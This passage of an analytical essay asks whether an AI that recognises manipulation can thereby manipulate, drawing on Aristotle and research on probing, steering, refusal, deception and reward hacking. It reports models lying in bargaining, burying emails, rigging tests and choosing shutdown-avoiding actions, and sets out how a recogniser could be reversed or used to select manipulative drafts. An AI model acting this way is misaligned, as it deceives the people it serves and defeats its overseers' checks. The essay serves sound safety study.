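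In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says speakers should be able to argue both sides of a question so that they can see the facts clearly and refute opponents who argue unfairly. He adds that "we must not make people believe what is wrong" (1355a). On this view, learning to produce bad arguments helps a speaker recognise them, which is the reverse of P4. But Aristotle also says that people use the same art to discern real and apparent means of persuasion, and that a sophist differs from others in his moral purpose, not his ability (1355b).

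Aristotle says that speakers must also understand the emotions, including what causes them and how to excite them (1356a). But he has already compared moving a judge to anger or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it (1354a). A speaker who followed all of this advice would know how to distort a judge's decision through emotion but would not do it. Aristotle accepts that someone could misuse such power to do great harm, and replies that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and every other good thing except virtue. This is a reasonable defence of teaching rhetoric, but in making it he concedes P4.

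Both philosophers had in mind a person who has mastered a whole art. A system that recognises manipulation might have much less skill than that, and its owner would then need some other way to turn recognition into manipulation.

### A curator with fifty apprentices

The curator who can't paint could still use her skill at spotting fakes to run a forgery business. She would hire apprentices to paint Vermeers and sell only the canvases in which she could find no fault.

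A system that recognises manipulation can make a persuader manipulative by selecting from its drafts. Suppose each draft independently has a 5% chance of being manipulative. If the persuader writes 50 drafts, the chance that at least one is manipulative is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and a perfect recogniser will find any that are. This requires no change to the persuader, whose drafts are still manipulative only 5% of the time.

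An imperfect recogniser also helps a dishonest mediator. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are manipulative, and the recogniser flags 80% of those (40) and 10% of the harmless ones (95). An honest mediator that sends only unflagged drafts reduces its share of manipulative messages from 5% to about 1.2%, while a dishonest one that sends only flagged drafts raises it to about 30%. The recogniser is therefore at least as useful to the dishonest mediator as to the honest one.

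However, a manipulative draft may not work. Tom might laugh at a clumsy guilt trip, for example. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found that how often a model attempted manipulation did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Suppose that only one in ten of the manipulative drafts, or 0.5% of all drafts, would get Tom to sign. The table compares two recognisers. One identifies manipulative drafts by their style and picks one at random. The other has an accurate listener model and picks a draft that would work on Tom, if there is one.

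| Drafts (all figures invented) | At least one is manipulative | Recogniser of style picks one that works | Listener model picks one that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 9% | 22% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 10% | 92% |

The recogniser of style can never do better than 10%, however many drafts it sees, because it can't tell the one that would work from the nine that wouldn't. With the listener model, more drafts make up for bad writing. The selection argument therefore strongly supports P4 only if the recogniser predicts how messages affect people, and supports it much less if the recogniser just knows what manipulation tends to look like.

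The argument also works only if the drafts vary enough to include a manipulative one. A language model's second draft often resembles its first, so 50 drafts may amount to only a few independent attempts. If developers had trained a mediator until only one draft in a million was manipulative, the chance of finding one among 50 drafts would be just 0.005%. An owner who controlled the training could overcome this by rewarding the mediator for drafts the recogniser flagged, which would make such drafts more common in the next round.

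### Two reversed objectives

Something like this happened by accident at OpenAI, according to *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue texts in a positive tone. People compared samples of its writing, and training rewarded the model for producing the kind they preferred. The researchers instructed them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text.

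Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, and the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the mistake when the run had finished. People had supplied the ratings so that the model would avoid such text, but with the sign reversed, the same ratings taught it to produce that text reliably.

OpenAI adds that reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. The bug also reversed the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from the language it originally learned. With both reversed, the model still wrote natural English. A mediator whose owner reversed only its penalty for manipulation might start sending Tom threats or nonsense, because a message can score badly without being persuasive. To get an effective manipulator, the owner would have to keep whatever makes the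 mediator's messages fluent and believable.

A recogniser trained on human ratings learns what the raters prefer, as another result from the same project shows. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 to summarise articles. The raters worked quickly and seem to have relied on a simple rule, preferring summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the model learned to copy. They even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary that a person had written.

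A recogniser of manipulation that learned from hurried raters would pick up their rules of thumb in the same way. Reversing it would produce messages that such raters readily call manipulative, which are probably easier for Tom to see through than most. The reversed recogniser would not specially reward manipulation that raters miss, which limits what an owner could gain from one that has learned only from people's opinions of messages. Reversing a recogniser that had learned from what tenants did after receiving the messages would be more dangerous.

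The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used software to search for new medicines, and the software penalised candidates that it predicted would be toxic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company deliberately reversed that objective. An arms-control conference had invited the company to talk about possible misuse. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's staff prepared for the talk by having the software reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated a large number of highly toxic candidates. The company had worked on improving health for decades, and its researchers wrote that they had never thought about possible misuse before.

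This software is a closer match for P4 than GPT-2 was, because it predicted effects on the body, as a listener model predicts effects on a person. It also had a generator that could propose new candidates. The researchers had added the toxicity prediction purely as a safeguard, and they needed no new knowledge to make the software seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. But nobody made any of the molecules, so the results were only predictions. A mediator that searched for the message most likely to panic Tom would also rely on predictions, and it might find messages that its listener model wrongly predicted would panic him.

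In both cases, people outside the system changed the objective, which shows that an owner, a thief or a careless programmer could make a safeguard cause harm. Whether a system could do this itself depends on whether it can consult its own recogniser before it sends a message. A language model that privately drafts and judges its messages can do so, but a mediator can't if its recogniser was used only in training and isn't part of the finished system.

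### The direction that detects and the direction that steers

A recogniser is easiest to reverse if the system uses the same internal representation for recognising and producing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this holds for truthfulness and sentiment. As a language model reads a text, it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can look for a direction in that space along which, for example, true answers lie further than false ones. They can use this direction as a probe, detecting the concept by measuring how far a new text's hidden state lies along it. They can also use it to steer the model, shifting the hidden state in that direction to make the output more truthful.

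An obvious candidate is the mean difference, written Δμ, which runs from the average hidden state of the false answers to that of the true ones. It often makes a poor probe because it ignores how much the answers vary within each group. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this. It divides Δμ, in effect, by the covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker examined a whole range of directions between the two,

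w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length one,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference.

The best probe and the best way to steer can differ. Suppose one microphone picks up a man's voice and the traffic near him, while a second picks up only the traffic. An engineer can tell whether he is speaking by subtracting the second signal from the first, so the second microphone is useful for detection. But to make his voice louder, she has to change how he speaks, and reducing the traffic noise won't do that.

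The researchers used three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They used answers to questions that people often get wrong for truthfulness, and positive and negative reviews for sentiment. They also measured how much each push disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences, and compared directions at the same level of disturbance so that none would seem better only because it changed the model more.

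The best probe scored an example with the concept higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with only 60% to 89% for the mean difference. But the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than to the best probe in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the comparison at other depths in the models.

How well the probe steered compared with the mean difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it had between 99% and 111%. For a third concept, whether the model was unable to answer a question, the probe steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma and somewhat worse in LLaMA.

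These results refute the simple version of P4, in which a good detector is also the best tool for producing what it detects. The weaker version still holds, because 21% is an effect. Someone with the labelled examples used to build the probe can also calculate the mean difference by subtracting one average from the other, which is less work than building the probe.

Even someone with only the finished probe might manage it. Sadeghi and Becker give an identity for the Fisher discriminant, which is the case λ = 0. If Σₕ is the covariance of all the hidden states, with both groups together, then

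Σₕw = c Δμ,

where c is a positive number. Multiplying the probe by Σₕ therefore gives back the mean difference, apart from its length. Calculating Σₕ requires examples from both groups but no labels. In the microphone example, the subtraction rule and some ordinary recordings would be enough to work out that the voice reaches only the first microphone. The identity holds exactly only under ideal conditions, and real probes come from limited data, so the recovered direction would be approximate.

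One of their findings is more favourable to the curator. They transferred directions from one model to another using maps fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of its advantage over chance. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. A developer who borrowed a recogniser from another company's model might therefore import more of its ability to detect than of its ability to produce. However, the researchers acknowledge that part of the loss may come from the maps.

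Nobody in this experiment tried to influence anyone. If steering towards manipulation worked as it did for sentiment, it would make a mediator's messages more manipulative in content and tone, but Tom might still ignore them.

### Good liars and good lie detectors

In *You can't kid a kidder* (2012), Wright, Berry and Bird asked whether people who are good at detecting lies are also good at telling them. Earlier research had focused on detection, at which most people do little better than chance, and had paid little attention to how people differ in their ability to lie. The researchers designed a competitive game in which participants told each other true and false statements and tried to spot the false ones.

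Wright and colleagues scored people's ability to lie and to detect lies using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer. Without it, someone who called every statement a lie would seem perfect at detecting lies. People who detected lies accurately also tended to make statements that others found hard to classify as true or false. The researchers suggested that a general ability for deception underlies both skills and varies from person to person.

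Plato's Socrates would have expected this, but it gives P4 only limited support. The study is correlational, as Live Science's *Liars* points out, so it can't show why the two skills go together. Perhaps people who learn to detect lies become better liars, or practice at lying teaches them what to listen for, or both skills depend on something else. P4 requires the first explanation. To test it, researchers could train half of a group to detect lies, then see whether that half had become harder to catch lying.

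The participants also lied because the researchers told them to. Live Science reports the researchers' defence that people are compelled to lie in ordinary life too, in situations involving bosses, parents and bad haircuts. The instruction is an advantage for P4, because P4 is about capability rather than propensity.

The finding that neither skill was related to the participants' intelligence or emotional ability is harder to reconcile with P4. If good liars and good detectors shared an understanding of other people's feelings, we would expect a test of emotional ability to show some sign of it. They may share something much narrower, such as knowing what a convincing statement sounds like. A mediator could know this and still be unable to predict that Tom would panic.

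Language models may not resemble people in this respect. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared how well models produced text and images with how well they understood the same kinds of output. The models sometimes outperformed people at producing, but consistently fell short of them at understanding. The two abilities were also less closely related in models than in people. The paper suggests that models learn to generate expert work directly from training on such work, without needing to understand it. These results come from 2023 models, which are far weaker than current ones.

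A gap of this kind doesn't refute P4, because the models could produce what they couldn't understand. A counterexample would be a system that understood manipulation and had persuasive skill but couldn't manipulate. Moore and colleagues' game had already raised doubt about whether production skill depends on the other grades of modelling, and this result adds to it.

### Facts and weaknesses

P4 also assumes that knowing a person's weaknesses makes a persuader more effective. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the density of information in a chatbot's messages moved people more than personalisation did. This suggests that an AI can be very persuasive while knowing little about the person it is talking to. In the game, too, o3 often persuaded people while hardly asking them anything.

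Aristotle's Rhetoric says that the theory of rhetoric, like that of medicine, deals with types of people rather than with individuals such as Socrates or Hippias (1356b). On this view, a speaker needs to know how anxious people generally react, and gains less from detailed information about one anxious person.

The finding helps the mediator's developers, because it suggests that a system could explain things persuasively without a detailed model of the listener. It also weakens P4. If knowing a listener's weaknesses adds little to persuasion, a mediator that learns Tom's weaknesses so that it can be careful with him doesn't become much more powerful.

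But an average over many people can hide large effects on a few. Suppose knowing people's weaknesses raises the chance of a signature by 30 percentage points for 3 tenants in 100 and doesn't affect the rest. The average gain is 0.9 points, which a researcher could easily dismiss, yet those three tenants are the ones a careful mediator most needs to protect. Fear is also less useful to a persuader on political questions, because someone asked about a tax can wait a week to make up his mind, whereas someone considering an offer that expires at midnight can't.

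Persuasion and manipulation also differ here. A message full of relevant facts may persuade Tom mainly by giving him good reasons, while a remark about his rent adds a little by frightening him. Knowledge of his fears would then account for little of the persuasion but most of the manipulation. A message full of facts can still be unfair, because a persuader can choose which facts to include, as o3 did.

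### Which grade brings the ability

How far P4 holds depends on which grade of modelling the mediator uses to avoid manipulation. Sensitivity brings a little ability to manipulate. If reversed, the crude filter that deletes "tonight" from messages to sleepless tenants would add the word, and some of those tenants would panic. A dishonest owner could also exploit information from the mediator that refers doubtful readers like Vera to a human. If he sent the notice only to those readers, each notice would be ten times as likely to reach a susceptible tenant, but 19 in 20 would still reach someone who wasn't susceptible.

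A listener model adds much more to a system's ability to manipulate. Combined with a writer that produces varied drafts, it lets the system choose the draft that will work. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 3 supports this for choices among a fixed set of messages. A mediator that invents a new way to break the news of the deadline gently, and predicts how Tom will take it, already has both the writer and the listener model. P4 is most plausible for this kind of mediator, which is also the kind P2 requires.

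A concept of manipulation adds little to that. The owner who earns a fee per signature wants the draft that gets the most signatures, and he doesn't care whether tenants sign because they are convinced or because they are frightened. He can use his listener model to find that draft without sorting the predicted changes into fair and unfair ones, as the honest mediator must. The owner would need the concept only to hide what he was doing, for example by choosing, among the drafts that work, one that an inspector wouldn't object to.

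The concept alone is not much use to him either. Given a full account of what Tom was thinking, a system might reliably judge that the deadline had manipulated him, yet be unable to predict beforehand that it would. Such a system could review complaints a week later, but it couldn't have warned the mediator or told a dishonest owner whom to frighten.

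## How knowledge and restraint relate in trained language models

If P3 is right, a language model that represents a vice well should be easier to restrain than one that represents it badly. If the argument's conclusion is also right, restraint is something beyond that knowledge, so further training could change one without changing the other. Researchers have tested both ideas, but mostly on toxic language and harmful requests, with only a few studies of manipulation.

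### Probes and steering

A model's replies don't always show what it has registered, so much of the evidence comes from probing and steering, the two methods that Sadeghi and Becker compared. Both use the model's activations, the numbers that make up its hidden states.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the mediator registers panic in tenants' messages. She collects a thousand messages, has people label each one as panicked or calm, and records the activations *h* that the mediator produces at one layer for each message. She then builds a probe by fitting weights *w* and a threshold *b* so that *w*·*h* is above *b* for panicked messages and below it for calm ones. If the probe also sorts new messages correctly, that layer carries information about panic.

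The probe might still rely on a shortcut, since panicked tenants may use more exclamation marks. Researchers check for this by training a second classifier on the words alone and testing both on phrasings that neither was trained on. They also fit probes to shuffled labels, because a classifier with thousands of input values can find patterns in noise.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. Steering can test this, much as altering the internal board did for the Othello network. While the model is writing, the researcher replaces *h* with

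*h* + α*v*,

where *v* is a direction, scaled to length one, and α is the strength of the push. If a push towards panic makes the mediator reply as it would to a panicked tenant, its replies depend on something that lies along that direction. A developer can also use steering as a restraint, by pushing the model away from whatever she wants it to avoid.

A push can also change other features. If the model represents formality along another direction *u*, the push changes formality by α(*v*·*u*). When the two directions are at right angles, *v*·*u* is zero and formality stays the same. If *v*·*u* is 0.8, a push of 10 away from panic changes formality by 8. If a feature was rare in the training data, the model may represent it in nearly the same direction as something unrelated, and then any push against one also changes the other.

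### A model that has read toxic text

Developers often remove toxic text from a model's training data. If a feature's rarity causes its direction to overlap with others, this filtering could make the remaining toxicity harder to suppress. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a tiny model that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute dot product between its direction and any other feature's. Common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. A rare feature's entanglement was higher, but fell as the researchers added examples of it.

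They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of each model's training data. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used an automatic tool to rate the results from 0 to 100. They also measured loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary web text.

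| Toxic share of training text | Steering away from toxicity | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. But weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points and the clean model's by only 5, with almost the same loss for both. Even with strong steering, the clean model was more toxic on ToxiGen than the other model was with weak steering. The advantage shrank when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, although these models, when steered, still did better than the steered clean model.

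The result is less clear on Real Toxicity Prompts. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28, so the same nominal strength may not steer both models equally. Comparing them at similar losses is fairer. At medium strength, the 10% model scored 14.3 with a loss of 2.85, no better than the clean model's 13.3 with a loss of 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 10% model still does better in the same comparison, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8.

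Steering requires access to a model's activations, but a plain instruction to avoid toxic content had a similar effect. It lowered the 10% model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 24.8, while the clean model's score barely changed, from 31.2 to 31.0. Such an instruction can help only a model that has some idea of what toxic content is.

Two common kinds of further training gave mixed results. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good replies, reduced the clean model's ToxiGen score to 39.3 and the 10% model's to 37.6, a negligible difference. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, reduced the scores to 38.9 and 27.5. Perhaps preference training works better on a model that can already represent what makes the worse reply bad, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

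Li and colleagues also looked for toxicity in each model's 384 attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of a text. Probes on the heads were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% toxic text than in the clean one, but more heads reached a high accuracy. The number of highly accurate heads matters because the steering method adjusts only 30. Detection kept improving up to 25% toxic text, while the benefit to steering peaked at 10%, so a model can get better at recognising toxic text without becoming easier to steer away from producing it.

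The models trained on toxic text were also trained on more text in total, because the researchers kept the amount of clean text constant. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the extra text didn't improve their prediction of ordinary web pages. A more important limitation for P3 is that the models trained only on clean text could also become less toxic, though with greater drawbacks. The experiment therefore suggests that knowing a vice makes restraint easier, which is a weaker claim than that restraint requires such knowledge.

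Toxicity also depends far less on the reader than manipulation does. A slur is offensive to almost anyone, so a model can learn much about toxicity from wording alone. To repeat the experiment for manipulation, researchers would need messages along with records of who read them and how each reader decided. No forum has that data ready to use.

### Representing harm and refusing

Companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot might refuse because it recognizes harm and has separately learned to decline, or training might have merged the two, so that the model's internal representation of "harmful" means only "to be refused". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the mistakes of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to distinguish between these possibilities.

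For each model, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, which also includes fixed markers that close the user's turn. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared these two averages with the activations for requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled the harmful average at the end of the request but the harmless average at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

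The researchers confirmed the difference by steering the models. Steering a model towards either harmfulness or refusal makes it refuse more often, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore added a question to harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Steering towards harmfulness tended to change the answer to yes, while steering towards refusal tended to leave it at no.

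Further training that made the models accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues used that representation to build a detector of unsafe requests, which performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically for this job. So restraint in these models is separate from knowledge, as the argument's conclusion requires, but this also means that someone can remove the restraint and leave the knowledge in place.

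They also found that the harmfulness direction varies with the kind of risk, while the refusal direction is much the same across all kinds. A mediator might similarly have one general habit of holding back and a separate representation of each thing to hold back from. If it had no representation of manipulation, strengthening the habit would make it more timid but no fairer to Tom.

The study concerns harm in users' requests. A mediator would have to judge its own message by its effect on someone else, and a model could be good at judging requests but poor at judging its own messages. The models studied are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the finding shows that this kind of separation is possible but not that current systems have it.

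### Registering what someone wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied something closer to a listener model. A person tells a chatbot about a birdhouse they built, after saying either that they're proud of it or that they want blunt criticism. The sentence about the birdhouse is identical in both versions, so only the earlier remark shows whether the person wants recognition or an evaluation.

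In all six models that Kwon tested, a probe could tell the two apart perfectly, even with new phrasings. A classifier given only the words was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When the model had to infer the wish from a remark that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, probes were right 87% to 95% of the time. This test is less conclusive, because the words alone were enough to get the right answer in 65% of cases.

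The models didn't always act on what they had detected. Three of them gave unwanted feedback to between 35% and 43% of the people who wanted only recognition. Steering one of the three, Qwen-3B, raised the share of replies that respected this wish from 65% to 98%. Steering along the difference between averages had failed at the layer where the probe worked best, but steering along the probe's own direction at a later layer succeeded. The relation between detecting and steering therefore differed from the one Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. At the strength that worked, steering could also make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism.

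The other three models respected the wish 82% to 93% of the time without help. Kwon, a single independent researcher, doesn't claim that larger models generally do better, and six models would be too few to show it. The experiment is also about a harmless habit of giving advice.

It still raises a possibility that P3 leaves open. Under P3, restraint requires information about the listener, but a model's activations may contain that information without it affecting what the model writes. A mediator could register that Tom wants time to think and still remind him about midnight, because its training has given it a habit of moving things along. A developer who used a probe to find a representation of panic would have to check separately that the mediator changes its behaviour when Tom panics. This also limits P4, because information that doesn't affect the mediator's output can't help it to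 manipulate anyone until somebody finds a way to connect that information to the output.

### Manipulation with and without instructions

None of these studies varied how much a model knew about manipulation or looked for manipulation in its activations. The work on manipulation itself measures behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind studied 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read static cards instead. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

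Another language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. The tested model could use these tactics more often when asked, so inability doesn't explain the lower rate. But that rate is still well above zero, and it might have been higher without the ban on deception.

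Holding back only slightly reduced the model's influence. On public policy, its effect on beliefs and behaviour didn't differ significantly whether or not it was asked to manipulate. Asking for manipulation had some effect on other topics, making people more likely to strengthen an existing belief about investments and to switch from one supplement to another. Conversations were less likely to succeed when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to succeed when it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings.

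These associations don't show that fear fails to persuade, since the model may have used it mainly on people who were already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. But if the tactics bring so little advantage on public policy, a low rate of using them there is weak evidence of a disposition against manipulation. The tactful doctor's restraint was better evidence because steering her patients would have worked.

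The cues are also features of the replies, whereas under P1 whether a message is manipulative depends on the listener. One of the eight cues is *false* urgency, and the landlord's deadline is real. A judge applying that definition could find no manipulation in the message to Tom, and would be right to find none in the same message to Ines.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. The scenarios varied in how much the model stood to gain by manipulating and how far it needed manipulation to succeed, and the instructions ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission.

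In the bargaining environment, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says it values them. If one copy values them at 1 and the other at 10, the first gets about 9 tokens when both are honest, but about 89 if it claims 80 instead. In one transcript, a model whose true value was 1 called for a fair and balanced outcome and then claimed 80. The researchers counted any overstatement of more than 10% as a lie.

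| Model | Lies when forbidden | Lies with no instruction | Lies when permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 47% |

These models could all lie, and none of them did when the instructions forbade it, so their restraint clearly wasn't due to inability. But the ban was easy to follow, because a model only had to compare the number it stated with the number it was given, without predicting how the other side would react. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a model could follow a ban on frightening people like Tom.

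The researchers also subtracted a penalty for misstating the value. When the penalty was so large that lying could never benefit a model, five of the six models almost stopped lying. Llama, the only one that doesn't reason before it answers, hardly changed. The five models' honesty under a penalty isn't evidence of a disposition to be honest, because a model that lies only when it benefits would behave the same way.

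An email-sorting task comes closer to the mediator's choice about what Tom gets to read. The model handled 20 messages for a product manager, under a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it buried important messages on that topic than other important messages. When they explicitly forbade burying messages, the difference was below 6 percentage points for five of the models and about 20 for Llama. When they permitted it, Llama's difference rose to 72 points, while Claude's stayed at zero in nearly every version of the task.

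Llama therefore obeyed the ban on lying in one environment and broke a similar ban in another. Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models by how much they manipulated when permitted to, and compared the rankings between pairs of environments. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order in both, and −1 the reverse order. The correlations averaged 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products. With only six models, large correlations in either direction can arise by chance, so this doesn't prove that models have no general tendency to manipulate, but it does give developers good reason not to rely on a test in one setting.

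The causes of manipulation also varied. In bargaining and email, instructions and real penalties mattered most. In sales and debates, where the model could distort facts, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered more. One seller of a worn car told the buyer that it had done 90,000 kilometres when it had done 150,000. A mediator paid per signature would be in a similar position if Tom had a strong claim, because the facts would give him a reason not to sign. A test that included only tenants with weak claims would miss this situation.

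The scores don't all measure manipulation in the sense of bypassing or exploiting someone's reasoning. In an environment about common funds, the score was how little a model contributed, and in one about a committee, it was how far the model's private ratings favoured one candidate. No people took part, and the researchers didn't check whether the models recognised they were being tested.

### When text about a vice teaches the vice

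The experiment with 4chan posts suggests that developers should let a model read about what it must avoid. But other work suggests that reading about a bad behavior can cause it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report that Anthropic published in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied models that earn a reward by defeating the purpose of a task. Such a model might rig a program's tests instead of writing a program that works.

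The researchers generated two sets of documents about reward hacking, neither of which contained demonstrations of it. One set describes Anthropic's model Claude as always hacking its rewards, and the other describes it as never doing so. They then continued training several models on one set or the other. In a small model called Haiku, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, while the second lowered it to 2.9%. Most of the other models changed in the same directions, but some of the weaker ones and one larger one did not.

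Both sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the subject can't explain why one raised the rate and the other lowered it. The difference came from how the documents portrayed Claude. So in a mediator's training data, a manual on pressure selling would be less worrying than a thousand stories in which AI advisers pressure their clients.

Realistic further training removed the worst effects, including attempts to rig tests, though some smaller ones remained. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful until they showed almost no sign of reasoning about how to maximise reward, then placed them in an environment that rewarded hacking. Models that had earlier been trained on text about a Claude that hacks its rewards began to reason about reward much more often than the rest. Their clean behaviour before that point had not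 revealed this difference.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about the much longer first stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Then they asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations where the bad action offered an AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

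A model trained on the usual mixture of text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with added documents about misbehaving AIs, 31% with most text about AI removed, and 9% with added documents about well-behaved AIs. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, adding the documents about misbehaving AIs made no difference. Removing most text about AI reduced the rate from 40% to 22%, and adding the documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 6%.

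The filtered model shows that ignorance can help, but the good examples helped much more. Many of them describe an AI that considers a bad action and decides against it. Tice and colleagues suggest that models benefit from seeing bad behavior and its rejection together, and they relate this to the experiment with 4chan posts. The equivalent for the mediator would be stories in which an adviser notices that a deadline would frighten someone and finds another way to mention it.

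Their comparison can't establish that the rejected temptation caused the difference, because the same documents portray AI systems as well behaved. The models may have learned only that AI assistants choose the good option. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a third set of documents, in which an AI behaves well without being tempted.

After further training, the model with extra bad examples chose the bad action less often than the model with the usual text, perhaps because the examples had made the behaviour easier for later training to target. But when the researchers added such documents only towards the end of the first stage, some of the increase in bad choices lasted. Since these models are small and the test was a choice between two written options, the results may not hold for a system that conducts a long negotiation.

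A model's knowledge that a behaviour is bad can cause problems if training then rewards that behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic, quoted in the blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), noticed that models that learned to hack their rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. They suspect the models had learned to associate the two during their initial training. Adding a line to the instructions that called reward hacking acceptable seemed to break the association. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

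In the deposit dispute, a mediator might learn that only bad advisers pressure people, and then be rewarded for getting signatures. If it began to pressure tenants, it could start to misbehave in other ways too, because it had learned to associate pressure with bad advisers. A good character would not necessarily stop it from pressuring tenants in the first place. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models already trained in rules or values still learned to hack their rewards when they practised on coding tasks that allowed it. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' chatbot had already had safety training, but it learned to manipulate gullible users from their feedback.

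### Keeping the knowledge out

The strongest case for keeping a model ignorant comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, argues that most safeguards only suppress what a model knows and that people often find ways around them. This fits the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can retrain the model, so a restraint that retraining can remove offers little protection.

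In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times better than existing methods that add safeguards after initial training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

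For this danger, a developer who wants reliability should prefer a model that can't do the harm to one that can but refrains. A model can help with cooking, tax returns and most of biology without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous. P2 rules out the same solution for a mediator, which can't be useful to Tom without knowing how a deadline might affect him.

Filtering would be harder as well. Texts about dangerous pathogens use distinctive terms and form a small part of what people write, whereas manipulation appears in novels, advertisements, advice columns and accounts of family quarrels, often without anyone naming it. Removing handbooks of sales tricks might make a model less skilled at producing manipulative messages, but the model would still learn from the remaining text how frightened people behave.

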